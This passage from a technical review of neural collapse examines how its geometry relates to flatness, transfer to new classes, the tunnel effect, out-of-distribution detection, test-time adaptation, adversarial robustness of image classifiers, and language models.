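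The two grokking studies used different tasks, networks and measures, any of which could explain the difference in timing. Timing also cannot establish a cause, as Han and colleagues point out.

### Training without collapse

Han and colleagues therefore tried to prevent collapse directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the loss

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}-\lambda\cdot\text{NCC}$$

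which rewards loose, poorly separated classes. With $\lambda=0.001$, the clustering measure dropped briefly and then rose throughout training, and the angles between the class means moved away from those of a simplex. Training and validation accuracy were the same as without the penalty, so in this setting good clustering was not necessary for the accuracy that the network reached.

That accuracy was only about 78%, because the main experiments used no data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) and no weight decay. With augmentation and a version of the network suited to small images, accuracy reached 94%, but the same penalty no longer kept the clustering measure high. A penalty ten times as strong made training unstable, and weaker ones had little or no effect. The experiment therefore does not show that a network can be highly accurate without collapse.

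The clustering measure also counts variation in every direction, including those that don't affect the class scores. The ten class scores of a ResNet-18 depend on at most ten of the 512 directions in its last hidden layer, so the network could reduce the penalty by spreading images out along the other 502 without changing any score.

A later experiment is consistent with this possibility. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) reused the penalty on CIFAR-10 and examined the class scores. Their magnitude potential measures how well a set of points covers a location, with less weight on points that have many close neighbours. For each image, they divided the potential from its own class by the potential from the whole data set. This ratio changed in almost the same way during training with and without the penalty, so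 the scores may have stayed clustered by class even though the representations had not.

Torkamani and colleagues take the result to mean that their ratio reflects generalisation whether or not a network collapses. But they compared the two networks' ratios, not their accuracy. The networks' training also differed, with the ordinary one trained on 50,000 images for 400 epochs and the penalised one on 40,000 for 250. The experiment therefore adds little evidence on whether collapse matters for accuracy.

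### Flatness as an alternative explanation

A trained network sits at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights barely raise the loss, and at a sharp one if they raise it a lot. Simple measures of flatness have a flaw. If one multiplies the representations by 10 and divides the last layer's weights by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights becomes 100 times as large. Relative flatness corrects for this by including the size of the weights. For one example, Han and colleagues compute it as

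$$\kappa=\lVert W\rVert_F^2\,\lVert h\rVert^2\sum_{c}p_c(1-p_c)$$

where $W$ holds the last layer's weights, $h$ is the representation and $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Despite the name, low values mean a flat minimum.

Han and colleagues prove that collapse leads to low values of $\kappa$. Suppose that the class means form a perfect simplex, that each has length $M$ after centring, and that each weight vector is $s$ times its class mean. The correct class then leads every other class by $g=sM^2C/(C-1)$, and

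$$\kappa\le s^2C^3M^4\,\frac{e^{-g}}{\big(1+(C-1)e^{-g}\big)^2}$$

For ten classes and $M=1$, the bound is about 90 at $s=5$, 1.5 at $s=10$ and 0.00009 at $s=20$. It falls because the weights grow only in proportion to $s$, while the probabilities of the wrong classes shrink exponentially. All three networks are equally collapsed, so the geometry alone does not make a minimum flat. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that flatness follows because training with cross-entropy keeps increasing $s$.

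The theorem also applies to a network that has collapsed on random labels, so a flat minimum does not guarantee generalisation either. Han and colleagues accept that flatness helps only if the training representations are representative of those of new inputs. They claim that flatness may be necessary for generalisation.

To test it, they rewarded sharp minima by subtracting a multiple of $\kappa$ from the loss. A ResNet on CIFAR-10 had low validation accuracy until they removed this term at epoch 200, after which accuracy rose sharply. $\kappa$ fell from about 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end of training. A vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet behaved similarly, as did two small language models fine-tuned to classify sentence sentiment.

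The penalty may interfere with learning in general as well as sharpen the minimum, and this interference could account for part of the delay. Since $\sum_c p_c(1-p_c)$ is large only when the network is uncertain, the penalty works against cross-entropy, which rewards confidence. Han and colleagues had to cap the weights and fix the length of the representations to keep training stable. They also applied standard regularisation after removing the penalty, which helped the networks recover.

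With the penalty kept on throughout, accuracy was about 60% instead of 78% on CIFAR-10 and about 38% instead of 43% on the ImageNet subset. Accuracy on the ImageNet subset was still far above the 1% chance level, although $\kappa$ had been about 22,000 at epoch 149 under the same penalty. These results are good evidence that sharp minima go with lower accuracy, but a network at a sharp minimum can still generalise considerably.

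## Neural collapse, new classes and unfamiliar inputs

Test accuracy measures performance only on new images of the classes a network was trained on. People often reuse a network for other classes, and it then needs distinctions that the original labels did not capture. Neural collapse shrinks these distinctions, so it should make a network worse at transfer.

### Two points for ten classes

Hui and colleagues put a limit on what a collapsed network can transfer. Suppose a network learns to sort ten equally common classes of image into two groups of five, such as animals and objects, and maps every image in a group to the same point. A classifier that tries to identify the ten classes from these representations alone can give at most two different answers, one for each point. Each answer is right for at most one of the five classes at that point, so the classifier gets at most 20% of the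 images right. With $k$ groups and $C$ equally common classes, the limit is $k/C$.

This limit applies only if new images collapse completely, which does not happen in practice. Hui and colleagues therefore tested whether partial collapse also harms transfer. They trained a fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones, and a ResNet-18 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to tell four kinds of object from four kinds of animal. They saved each network at several stages of training, then continued training each saved copy on new images with finer labels (ten digits or eight CIFAR-10 classes). On both data sets, copies that had collapsed more on their original training images reached lower accuracy on the finer task.

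Collapse grows during training, so the more collapsed copies had generally trained for longer, and other effects of long training could explain part of the drop. The MNIST comparison used only 100 test images, so a single image shifts the result by one percentage point. Hui and colleagues retrained every layer, so the results do not show how much information the collapsed representations still contained.

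### What remains inside a collapsed class

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for that remaining information. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five pair labels. The usual measures showed neural collapse to five clusters, and complete collapse would limit a ten-way classifier to 50% accuracy. But each cluster consisted of two smaller ones, which matched the original classes. They split each cluster in two without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. It scored over 93% on the original ten-class test, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

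This is compatible with a low NC1, which measures how large the variation within a class is but not how it is organised. Two groups of points can be very close together and still be separable if the points within each group are even closer to each other.

The hidden structure persisted through 1,000 epochs of training. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks, and it also depended on how different the merged classes were. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official groups of related CIFAR-100 classes, the representations of bicycles mixed with those of motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, although bicycles and motorcycles stayed separate from buses and trains. Classes grouped at random remained much more separable.

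Yang and colleagues also prove that a small network keeps two clusters with the same label apart. This seems to contradict the theorem on feature averaging, in which every unit responds equally to all the clusters of a label. The difference may come from the non-linearity, which Yang and colleagues take to be cubic for small inputs. Min and Vidal found that powers above 2 make units specialise in single clusters, so the separation may not occur in ordinary ReLU networks.

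In the CIFAR-10 experiments, clusters that reflected the images themselves appeared early in training, and merging by label came later. This would explain why the less collapsed copies transferred better in Hui and colleagues' experiments.

### Collapse that carries over to new classes

In apparent contrast, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) found in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* that collapse can extend to classes absent from training, making them easy to learn from a few examples. They measure the collapse of two classes by $V$, the average of their variances, divided by the squared distance between their means. Han and colleagues' clustering measure is the sum of $V$ over all pairs of classes.

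The theory treats classes as random draws from one large pool, in the way that ordinary learning theory treats examples. Some of the drawn classes serve for training (the source classes) and others for transfer. With $l$ source classes, the average $V$ between two new classes is at most the average between source classes plus terms that shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt l$. A low $V$ in turn limits the error of a classifier that picks the nearest class mean. With $k$ new classes and $n$ labelled examples of each, the expected error is at most

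$$16(k-1)\,V\Big(1+\frac1n\Big)$$

For five new classes with five examples each, this is 7.7% if $V=0.001$. If $V=0.01$ it is 77%, barely better than guessing.

The bound is loose partly because $V$ counts variation in every direction. In a layer of 512 units where both classes have variance 0.01 in each direction and their means are a distance of 1 apart, $V=5.12$ and the bound is useless. But a nearest-mean classifier would almost never err, because the standard deviation along the line between the means is 0.1 and the boundary is 0.5 from each mean. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore requires collapse only along the directions that affect the decision.

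Galanti and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 5 and 60 source classes, froze the networks, and fitted a linear classifier to a few images from each of five new classes. With more source classes, the source classes collapsed less because the task was harder, but the new classes formed tighter clusters and accuracy on them rose. On Mini-ImageNet, a benchmark for learning from few examples, their best version scored 61.3% with one image per class and 74.7% with five, compared with 20% for guessing. The best methods in their comparison scored 65.7% and 82.1%. For their best version, they chose a network from the first 60 epochs because longer training overfitted to the source classes.

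### What separates the two results

Hui and colleagues measured collapse on the training classes, while Galanti and colleagues measured it on new classes and attribute the good transfer to tight clusters of those classes. Both groups found that networks with less collapse on their training classes transferred better, although one group varied the length of training and the other the number of classes.

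The guarantee for new classes also does not cover the superclass experiments. These had only two source classes, so the term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt l$ with the number of source classes $l$ is still large. The new classes were subdivisions of the old ones rather than new draws from the same distribution of classes. The bound also divides by the squared distance between the closest class means, so if cats and dogs share one "animal" point, that distance is zero and the bound is infinite.

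Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, derive the role of the source classes from the training process. They analyse a wide two-layer network after one step of gradient descent on two classes. The learned part of its representation depends on an input $x$ only through $\beta\cdot x$, where

$$\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_ix_i$$

and $y_i$ is $1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. With equally common classes, $\beta$ is half the difference between the class means. The fate of a new class with mean $\mu$ depends on $\beta\cdot\mu$:

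- If $\beta\cdot\mu$ is far from zero, the class forms a tight cluster.
- If two new classes have values of opposite sign, they move apart, and more so the larger the values.
- If two new classes have the same sign, the network assigns both to one training class and they blur together.
- If $\beta\cdot\mu$ is near zero, training has added nothing useful, and only the random initial features can tell the class from others.

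A large set of source classes therefore helps if it gives each new class its own counterpart. Yoo and colleagues tested this with ResNets trained on cars, birds, products or clothing. In 29 of 32 experiments, networks clustered new classes best when these came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding every ImageNet class to the training set had no clear advantage over adding only the related ones. They also removed new classes that shared a counterpart in the training set with another new class. Accuracy, the share of images whose nearest neighbour has the same class, rose by an average of 2.3 points more than when they removed the same number of classes at random. The difference ranged from −6.0 to 12.7 points.

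### The tunnel effect

Collapse also affects layers before the last one. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (*The Tunnel Effect*, 2023) trained linear probes on every layer of image classifiers and found that the networks split into two parts. The early layers, called the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The later layers, called the tunnel, add little accuracy but compress the representations. In a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, a probe on the 7th layer reached 95% of the final accuracy. Over the remaining layers, the number of directions with non-negligible variance fell to about the number of classes.

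"The Tunnel Effect" (Masarczyk et al., 2023) describes a "tunnel" of later layers that compress representations and add little to accuracy on the training task. Probes trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen lost accuracy inside the tunnel, and the best layer for these classes was usually the last one before it. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and lost transfer accuracy earlier. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel. The compression began within the first 75 training steps, long before the terminal phase in which Papyan and colleagues studied neural collapse.

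Masarczyk and colleagues used only 32-pixel images and at most 100 classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained 64 networks under more varied conditions and fitted 8,604 probes. To measure the tunnel, they divided probe accuracy at the last hidden layer by probe accuracy at the best layer, so 100% means no tunnel. Of the 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels (below 80%) and four had practically none. The table compares otherwise matched networks, averaged over eight transfer data sets.

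| Change | Accuracy kept before | Accuracy kept after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random crops and flips of the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Shortening a VGG network from 17 layers to 11 | 69.4% | 89.2% |
| Removing the early pooling steps that shrink 32-pixel images | 64.9% | 84.4% |

The number of source classes mattered most. Increasing it from 10 to 100, with the training set fixed at 10,000 images, greatly reduced the tunnel. Adding more images of each class had a relatively small effect. Higher resolution also helped. Of eight widely used networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only the two ResNet-50s had a tunnel, and it was weak. Harun, Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a revised hypothesis in which the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can fill the whole network. But they measured the tunnel relative to each network's own best layer, so a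 network without a tunnel can still transfer badly.

The two groups also disagree about what the late layers learn. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. When they combined the early layers from the first task with the tunnel from the second, accuracy on the first task stayed at about 92%, which suggests that the tunnel compresses inputs the same way whatever the task. Harun, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. The swap cut accuracy on the first set from 74.4% to 54.3%, so in that network the late layers had learned something specific to the task.

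### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that collapse makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect but harms transfer to new classes. Across the layers of a VGG17 trained on ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes), the strength of collapse had a correlation of 0.77 with how well a layer detected unfamiliar images and −0.60 with how well it supported classifiers for new classes. Collapse increases with depth, so other properties that change from layer to layer could produce the same correlations.

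They therefore designed a network that uses different layers for the two tasks. An encoder supplies the representations for transfer, and an extra term in its loss keeps them spread out:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\ne n}\lVert\bar z_n-\bar z_i\rVert$$

Here $\bar z_n$ is the encoder's representation of image $n$ in a batch of $N$, rescaled to length 1. The term estimates negative entropy, up to constants. As a class shrinks to a point, the distance to the nearest neighbour goes to zero and the penalty grows without limit. A typical distance of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3, and a distance of 0.001 gives 6.9.

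A two-layer projector follows the encoder, with its weights fixed as simplex ETFs. Its output, also rescaled to length 1, feeds the classifier. The detector computes $\log\sum_c e^{s_c}$ from the class scores $s_c$ and flags inputs as unfamiliar when this value is low. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. An uninformative score would have an error of 95%. The table gives averages over eight data sets of unfamiliar classes. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse.

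| Network | Representation | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Ordinary network | 0.77 | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| | Encoder | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| | Projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18 | Ordinary network | 1.11 | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| | Encoder | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| | Projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Ordinary network | 2.47 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
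| | Encoder | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| | Projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

In every network, the projector was better at detection and the encoder at transfer, and accuracy on the original classes was less than one point lower than in the ordinary network. Detection was still poor, since even the best version accepted 65% of the unfamiliar images.

The results do not show that NC1 by itself determines detection. The ordinary VGG17 had collapsed more than the encoder but was worse at detecting unfamiliar images. A one-layer projector had a slightly lower NC1 than a two-layer one (0.375 against 0.393), yet its detection error was 87.4%.

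Much of the gain in transfer came from a separate change to the normalisation. Most image classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales activations with statistics from the whole batch. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan replaced it with group normalisation, which uses each image separately, and standardised the weights. When they kept batch normalisation in their VGG17 design, the transfer error was 52.0%, worse than the ordinary network's 49.5%. The replacement also weakened collapse in the encoder, so the result still fits their account.

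Other researchers dispute that collapse helps detect unfamiliar inputs. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), Haas and colleagues found in 2023 that nearly collapsed representations make unfamiliar inputs harder to separate, and that rescaling representations to a common length partly corrects this. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan instead cite the same work as evidence that rescaling helps by strengthening collapse.

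*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse makes a detector miss simple geometric structures by concentrating the variance of the features in a few directions. If an unfamiliar input's features differ from a cat's only in directions that do not affect the class scores, it gets exactly the cat's scores, so no detector based on the scores alone can flag it. A detector that also uses those directions might, unless earlier layers have already erased the difference.

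### Realigning images from a shifted source

Sometimes the classes are familiar but the images have changed, for example because of noise, blur or snow. Test-time adaptation updates a trained network on such images as they arrive, without labels. Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation*, base a method on NC3, the alignment of class means with classifier weights. NC3 needs labels to compute the means, so they use the distance between a single image's representation $h$ and the weight vector $w_c$ of class $c$:

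$$d_c=\left\lVert\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}-\frac{w_c}{\lVert w_c\rVert}\right\rVert$$

During training, the distance between an image's representation and the correct class's weights shrinks towards zero. When the network misclassifies a corrupted image, the representation is far from the correct weights and closer to those of a wrong class, and the gap widens as the corruption gets worse. Chen, Du and colleagues call this misalignment the main cause of the errors. But if all the weight vectors have the same length, the class with the highest score is always the one whose weights are closest to the representation, so the misalignment is largely another description of the misclassification.

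The correct class is unknown at test time, and the network's prediction is unreliable on badly corrupted images. The method therefore ranks the classes by a mixture of distance and predicted probability, and pulls the representation towards the weights of the top few classes. It also makes predictions more confident and ignores images on which the network is very uncertain.

A vision transformer without adaptation correctly classified 38.9% of the most severely corrupted images in ImageNet-C, which adds 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with Tent, an older method that only makes predictions more confident, to 63.9% with the strongest competitor in the main comparison, and to 66.5% with the new method. Removing the alignment step cut the new method's accuracy to 53.2%, and removing the confidence step instead cut it to 54.0%, so the gain depends on using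 both.

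## Neural collapse under adversarial attack

Like noise and blur, an adversarial attack pushes an image's representation away from the weights of its class, but it is designed to do so. Papyan and colleagues expected networks to become harder to attack as they collapse, because they inferred that neural collapse gives the last layer a kind of stability. Solving $y=Mx$ for $x$ amplifies errors in $y$ if the non-zero singular values of $M$ differ widely. If two of these values are 1 and 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the direction of the smaller value becomes an error of 10 in the solution. The class means of a simplex form a matrix whose non-zero singular values are all equal, so errors are not amplified more in one of these directions than in another.

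### The 2020 measurements

They tested this on 100 test images for each of their 21 pairings of data set and architecture. At different stages of training, they attacked the images with DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the class boundaries by flat surfaces and moves the image towards the nearest one. Their measure of robustness is

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{\lVert r(x_i)\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i\rVert_2}$$

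where $r(x_i)$ is the smallest change that alters the predicted class of image $x_i$. A value of 0.05 means that an attacker must add a perturbation 5% as long as the image itself. DeepFool finds a short perturbation but not always the shortest, so the measure can overstate robustness.

Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the measure rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452. The median better describes a typical network because the gains were very uneven. At least 11 of the 21 networks gained no more than 0.0252, so the other ten must have gained at least 0.49 on average, about half the length of an image.

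That typical gain is small compared with commonly used attacks. In CIFAR-10, pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, so a change of 8/255 in every value has a relative length of about 0.125, five times the median gain. A network could therefore become measurably more robust during the terminal phase and still fail on every image at 8/255. As with the gains in test accuracy, the comparison also cannot separate the effect of collapse from that of longer training.

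*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) still lists adversarial robustness among the benefits of collapse. One of the two papers it cites for this dates from 2016, four years before neural collapse was first described. The robustness gain that Koromilas and colleagues report is on ImageNet-C, whose images are corrupted, not adversarial.

### Attacks that move images between classes

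Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, attacked collapsed networks. They trained a VGG and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, with three runs of each, and repeated the experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They then attacked the training images with ten steps of projected gradient descent, changing each pixel value by up to 2/255 per step and 8/255 in total. In other experiments they limited the $\ell_2$ length of the perturbation instead.

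The standard networks showed neural collapse on clean training images, as expected. The attack cut their accuracy to 0%. The attacked images of a class no longer clustered around one point, and the class means no longer formed a simplex. Weaker attacks of 2/255 and 4/255 disrupted this structure less.

Although the simplex is fragile under adversarial attack, random noise of the same size had almost no effect on it. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 has a length of about 1.74 in a CIFAR-10 image, which is also the attack's maximum length. But as in the feature-averaging model, hardly any of the noise lies along the direction to which the network is most sensitive.

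Su and colleagues then grouped the attacked images by the class the network predicted instead of by the true class. The mean of each such group pointed almost the same way as the clean mean of the predicted class, although the lengths of the means varied. They call this cluster leaping. They find it surprising because the attack only raises the loss on the true label and has no instruction to aim at another class. The gradient offers a partial explanation. With respect to the representation $h$, the gradient of the loss is

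$$\nabla_h\mathcal L=\sum_j p_jw_j-w_y$$

where $p_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$ and $w_j$ its weight vector. Once one wrong class $t$ has most of the probability, this is close to $w_t-w_y$, so further steps favour movement towards the weights of $t$. In a collapsed network those weights point along the mean of $t$.

Untargeted attacks send different numbers of images to different classes, which distorts the collapse measures. Su and colleagues therefore also ran targeted attacks, in which every image of class 1 had to become class 2, every image of class 2 had to become class 3, and so on, with the last class becoming class 1. All of these attacks succeeded. The class means of the attacked images again formed the equal angles of a simplex and lined up with the clean means of the target classes. But these means differed in length, and the attacked images were more scattered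 around them than clean images are around theirs. A small perturbation thus moves a representation almost exactly into the direction of another class's mean, but not precisely onto that mean.

### Distances between representations and distances between inputs

A network can place its classes as far apart as possible and still fail under a tiny perturbation, because collapse describes the distances between the representations of the training images, while robustness depends on how far a small change in the input moves a representation.

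A network with one input number makes the difference clear. Suppose that one class has inputs between 1 and 2, the other has inputs between −2 and −1, and the representation is

$$h(x)=\tanh\big(100(x-b)\big)$$

With $b=0$ or $b=0.9$, the network maps every input of the first class to within $10^{-8}$ of 1 and every input of the second to within $10^{-8}$ of −1. Both networks have collapsed and separate the classes equally well, and no measure of collapse on the training data could distinguish them. But the boundary is at $b$, so an attacker who starts from $x=1$ has to move the input by 1 when $b=0$ and by only 0.1 when $b=0.9$.

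Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, state the missing condition. Suppose that the classifier's decision stays the same whenever the representation of $x$ moves by at most $\epsilon$. Suppose also that the network moves the representation by at most $L$ times any change in the input:

$$\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\quad\text{for all }x'$$

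Then an input change smaller than $\epsilon/L$ cannot alter the decision, because it moves the representation by less than $\epsilon$. In the one-number example, $\epsilon$ is 1 in both networks, but at $x=1$, $L$ is about 1.9 for $b=0$ and about 17 for $b=0.9$. The decision is therefore guaranteed to stay the same within a radius of about 0.5 in the first network and about 0.06 in the second.

For a classifier that picks the nearest class mean, $\epsilon$ is half the difference between the representation's distance to the nearest wrong mean and its distance to the right one. A fully collapsed network is such a classifier, and it maps every training image to its class mean. With ten classes and class means of length 1, any two means are 1.49 apart, so $\epsilon$ is 0.745 for every training image. Collapse therefore provides the $\epsilon$ needed for a guarantee, but it puts no limit on $L$.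 Multiplying all the representations by ten would also multiply both $\epsilon$ and $L by ten, leaving the radius unchanged.

The networks that Su and colleagues attacked must have stretched distances very unevenly. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are about 20 apart by the same estimate of pixel variation. Two images of one class can be nearly that far apart and still be mapped to the same point, while a chosen change of at most 1.74 moves an image's features to a different corner. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves a general version for single inputs, showing that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and an arbitrarily small loss at a point and still have an arbitrarily large local $L$ there.

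*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) takes the more hopeful view that low variation within a class implies a function that is nearly flat around the training points. This inference is weak because flatness at a point does not determine how far the flat region extends. In the one-number example, both networks are flat at $x=1$, but the flat region extends ten times as far in one of them. The unconstrained features model cannot determine this distance, because it assigns representations only to the training images. Su and colleagues point out that a theory of collapse and robustness would have to go beyond that model.

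### Robustness that arrives late

Longer training can make a network robust in some settings. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tested networks against adversarial attacks throughout training. A ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist projected gradient descent after about 10,000 steps, well after it had learned to classify clean images, an effect they call delayed robustness. By 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on attacked test images as on clean ones.

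They explain this through the geometry of ReLU networks. Such a network is a linear function plus a constant within each region of input space where the same units are active. Early in training, the borders between these regions crowd around the training images. Later, they move towards the boundaries between classes, leaving large regions around the images where the function is smooth.

This could account for the rise that Papyan and colleagues measured, but its timing does not closely match that of collapse. In an MNIST network, stronger weight decay made robustness emerge later, whereas Sakamoto and Sato found that it makes collapse happen earlier. Batch normalisation prevented this late robustness or greatly postponed it, yet the VGG networks that Papyan and colleagues and Su and colleagues trained with batch normalisation still collapsed. Humayun and colleagues mention a possible connection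 with neural collapse but do not investigate it.

One doubt about the result is that projected gradient descent may fail only because the network is extremely confident, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss tiny. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, therefore used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. They still saw robustness rise late in training, in image classifiers and in small language models, though at small radii such as 0.03 on MNIST and 0.001 for a language model with 160 million parameters.

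Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the rise to massive activations, a handful of units with values far larger than the rest. These large values push a representation away from the points at which later units switch on or off. When they set the four largest activations of a small language model to zero, the share of predictions that survived an attack fell from 59% to 2%. Removing four random activations left it at 57%. Removing the four largest also cut clean accuracy from 63% to 26%, so part of the loss may be general damage. Their explanation does not involve class means or a simplex.

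### Robust training with and without collapse

Adversarial training made collapse more robust. Su and colleagues trained the same networks on images that they attacked again at each step, until the networks correctly classified every training image, clean or attacked. The class means of the clean images then formed a simplex, as did those of the attacked images. The angle between matching class means shrank towards zero, so the two simplices coincided. The attacked images stayed more spread out around the corners than the clean ones. A classifier that picked the nearest class mean was also robust to the attacks.

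Although the networks never trained on clean images, these collapsed more tightly than the attacked ones. This is probably because the attack searches for the worst image within the allowed radius, which includes the clean image. A network that handles the worst image well should handle the clean one at least as well.

The match between the two simplices suggests that robustness might require collapse, but another method of robust training contradicts this. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimises

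$$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x),f(\bar x)\big)$$

where $\bar x$ is the attacked image. The Kullback–Leibler term measures how much the predicted probabilities for the clean and attacked images differ, and Su and colleagues set its weight $\beta$ to 6. Both terms fell to almost zero. But the variation within classes remained about ten times as large as under adversarial training, on clean and attacked images alike, and the class means did not approach a simplex. The result held for both architectures, all three data sets and both kinds of perturbation limit.

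Collapse is not sufficient for robustness, since the standard networks collapsed fully but misclassified every attacked image. The evidence that it is not necessary is a little weaker, because it comes from one training method and 400 epochs may be too few to rule out a very slow approach to collapse. Robustness was also limited, with both kinds of robust network scoring below 40% on attacked test images. Their representations of these images did not form a simplex. Late in adversarial training, accuracy on these images rose while the class means moved further from equal angles and lengths.

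### Where in the network the attack takes effect

Su and colleagues also measured how attacked images clustered by class at each layer of the standard networks. In the early layers, attacked images clustered as much as clean ones did. A difference appeared only in later layers, as one would expect if each layer amplifies the perturbation a little.

Classifying images by the nearest class mean in an early layer gave the correct class for about 40% of the attacked images, compared with none at the output. This accuracy was about the same for training and test images. It was higher than in the early layers of adversarially trained networks, though the two are not directly comparable because the attacks were made separately for each network.

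The 40% figure probably overstates how robust the early layers are, because the attack targeted the output of the whole network. An attack on the early-layer classifier itself would very likely succeed more often. The result still shows that the damage occurred in the later layers, since the early layers retained the information needed to classify those images.

### Defences built around class points

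Several recent defences impose a geometry on the representations instead of letting one emerge. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) fixes the last layer as a simplex ETF in networks that recognise objects from 3D point clouds. It adds learnable rotations of the simplex because some classes have over ten times as many examples as others. It also adds a loss that tightens classes and pushes similar ones apart. In one network, accuracy under attack on a 40-class data set rose from 27.2% to 80.9%, while the best competing defence reached 46.9%. The gain comes from the full method, so it does not isolate the effect of the simplex.

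*CCAR* (2026) argues for replacing the simplex, in which every class uses all the dimensions together. Its method gives each class a separate block of dimensions and leaves nearly inactive areas between the blocks to absorb perturbations. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) instead pulls attacked representations towards class points learned from clean images. This enforces the match between clean and attacked representations that Su and colleagues saw emerge in adversarial training. The paper reports better clean and robust accuracy than other defences on CIFAR-100, including under AutoAttack.

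The choice of attack matters for all such claims. According to Khan and colleagues, Croce and Hein retested 49 published defences when they introduced AutoAttack in 2020, and found lower robust accuracy than first reported for all but one. The difference exceeded 30 percentage points in eight cases.

Khan and colleagues themselves work on $L$. For each training image $x_i$ they draw a noisy neighbour $y_i$ and add a penalty whenever the network stretches the distance between the two by more than a chosen factor:

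$$\sum_i\max\Big(0,\ \lVert h(x_i)-h(y_i)\rVert^2-L^2\lVert x_i-y_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

The network then classifies each image by the nearest class point. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.20 per pixel, it kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent, while all the networks without the penalty lost nearly all their accuracy. Combining the penalty with the class points worked better than using either alone.

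The theorem does not certify these networks, because the penalty covers only random neighbours. An MNIST image has 784 input dimensions, so for small changes a network can stretch distances up to $\sqrt{784}=28$ times as much in its most sensitive direction as in a typical random direction. An $L$ that holds for nearly all noisy neighbours may therefore still fail in the direction an attacker would choose.

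## Why language models collapse only in part

The image classifiers above had at most 1,000 classes, and every image had one correct label. A language model is also a classifier, but it is much harder to collapse. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it, called the context. The model turns the context into a representation $h$, and the last layer gives every token $c$ in the vocabulary a score $w_c\cdot h$. Each token is therefore a class, and the examples of the class "dog" are all the contexts followed by "dog".

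### The assumptions that fail

Full collapse assumes few classes, equal class sizes, unambiguous labels and training long past zero error. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) point out that language modelling meets none of these conditions. They used TinyStories, a dataset of about two million children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which contains 29,233 different tokens.

The shortage of dimensions is the mildest problem. A simplex of 29,233 classes needs 29,232 dimensions, and their widest model had 1,024. But the root-mean-square cosine between $C$ vectors in $d$ dimensions can be as low as

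$$\sqrt{\frac{C-d}{d\,(C-1)}}$$

which is 0.03 here, so the class means could still be almost perpendicular. Unequal class sizes distort the arrangement too. A token in TinyStories has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000, and a large enough imbalance can make rare classes merge. Neither problem stops the examples of each class from shrinking to a point.

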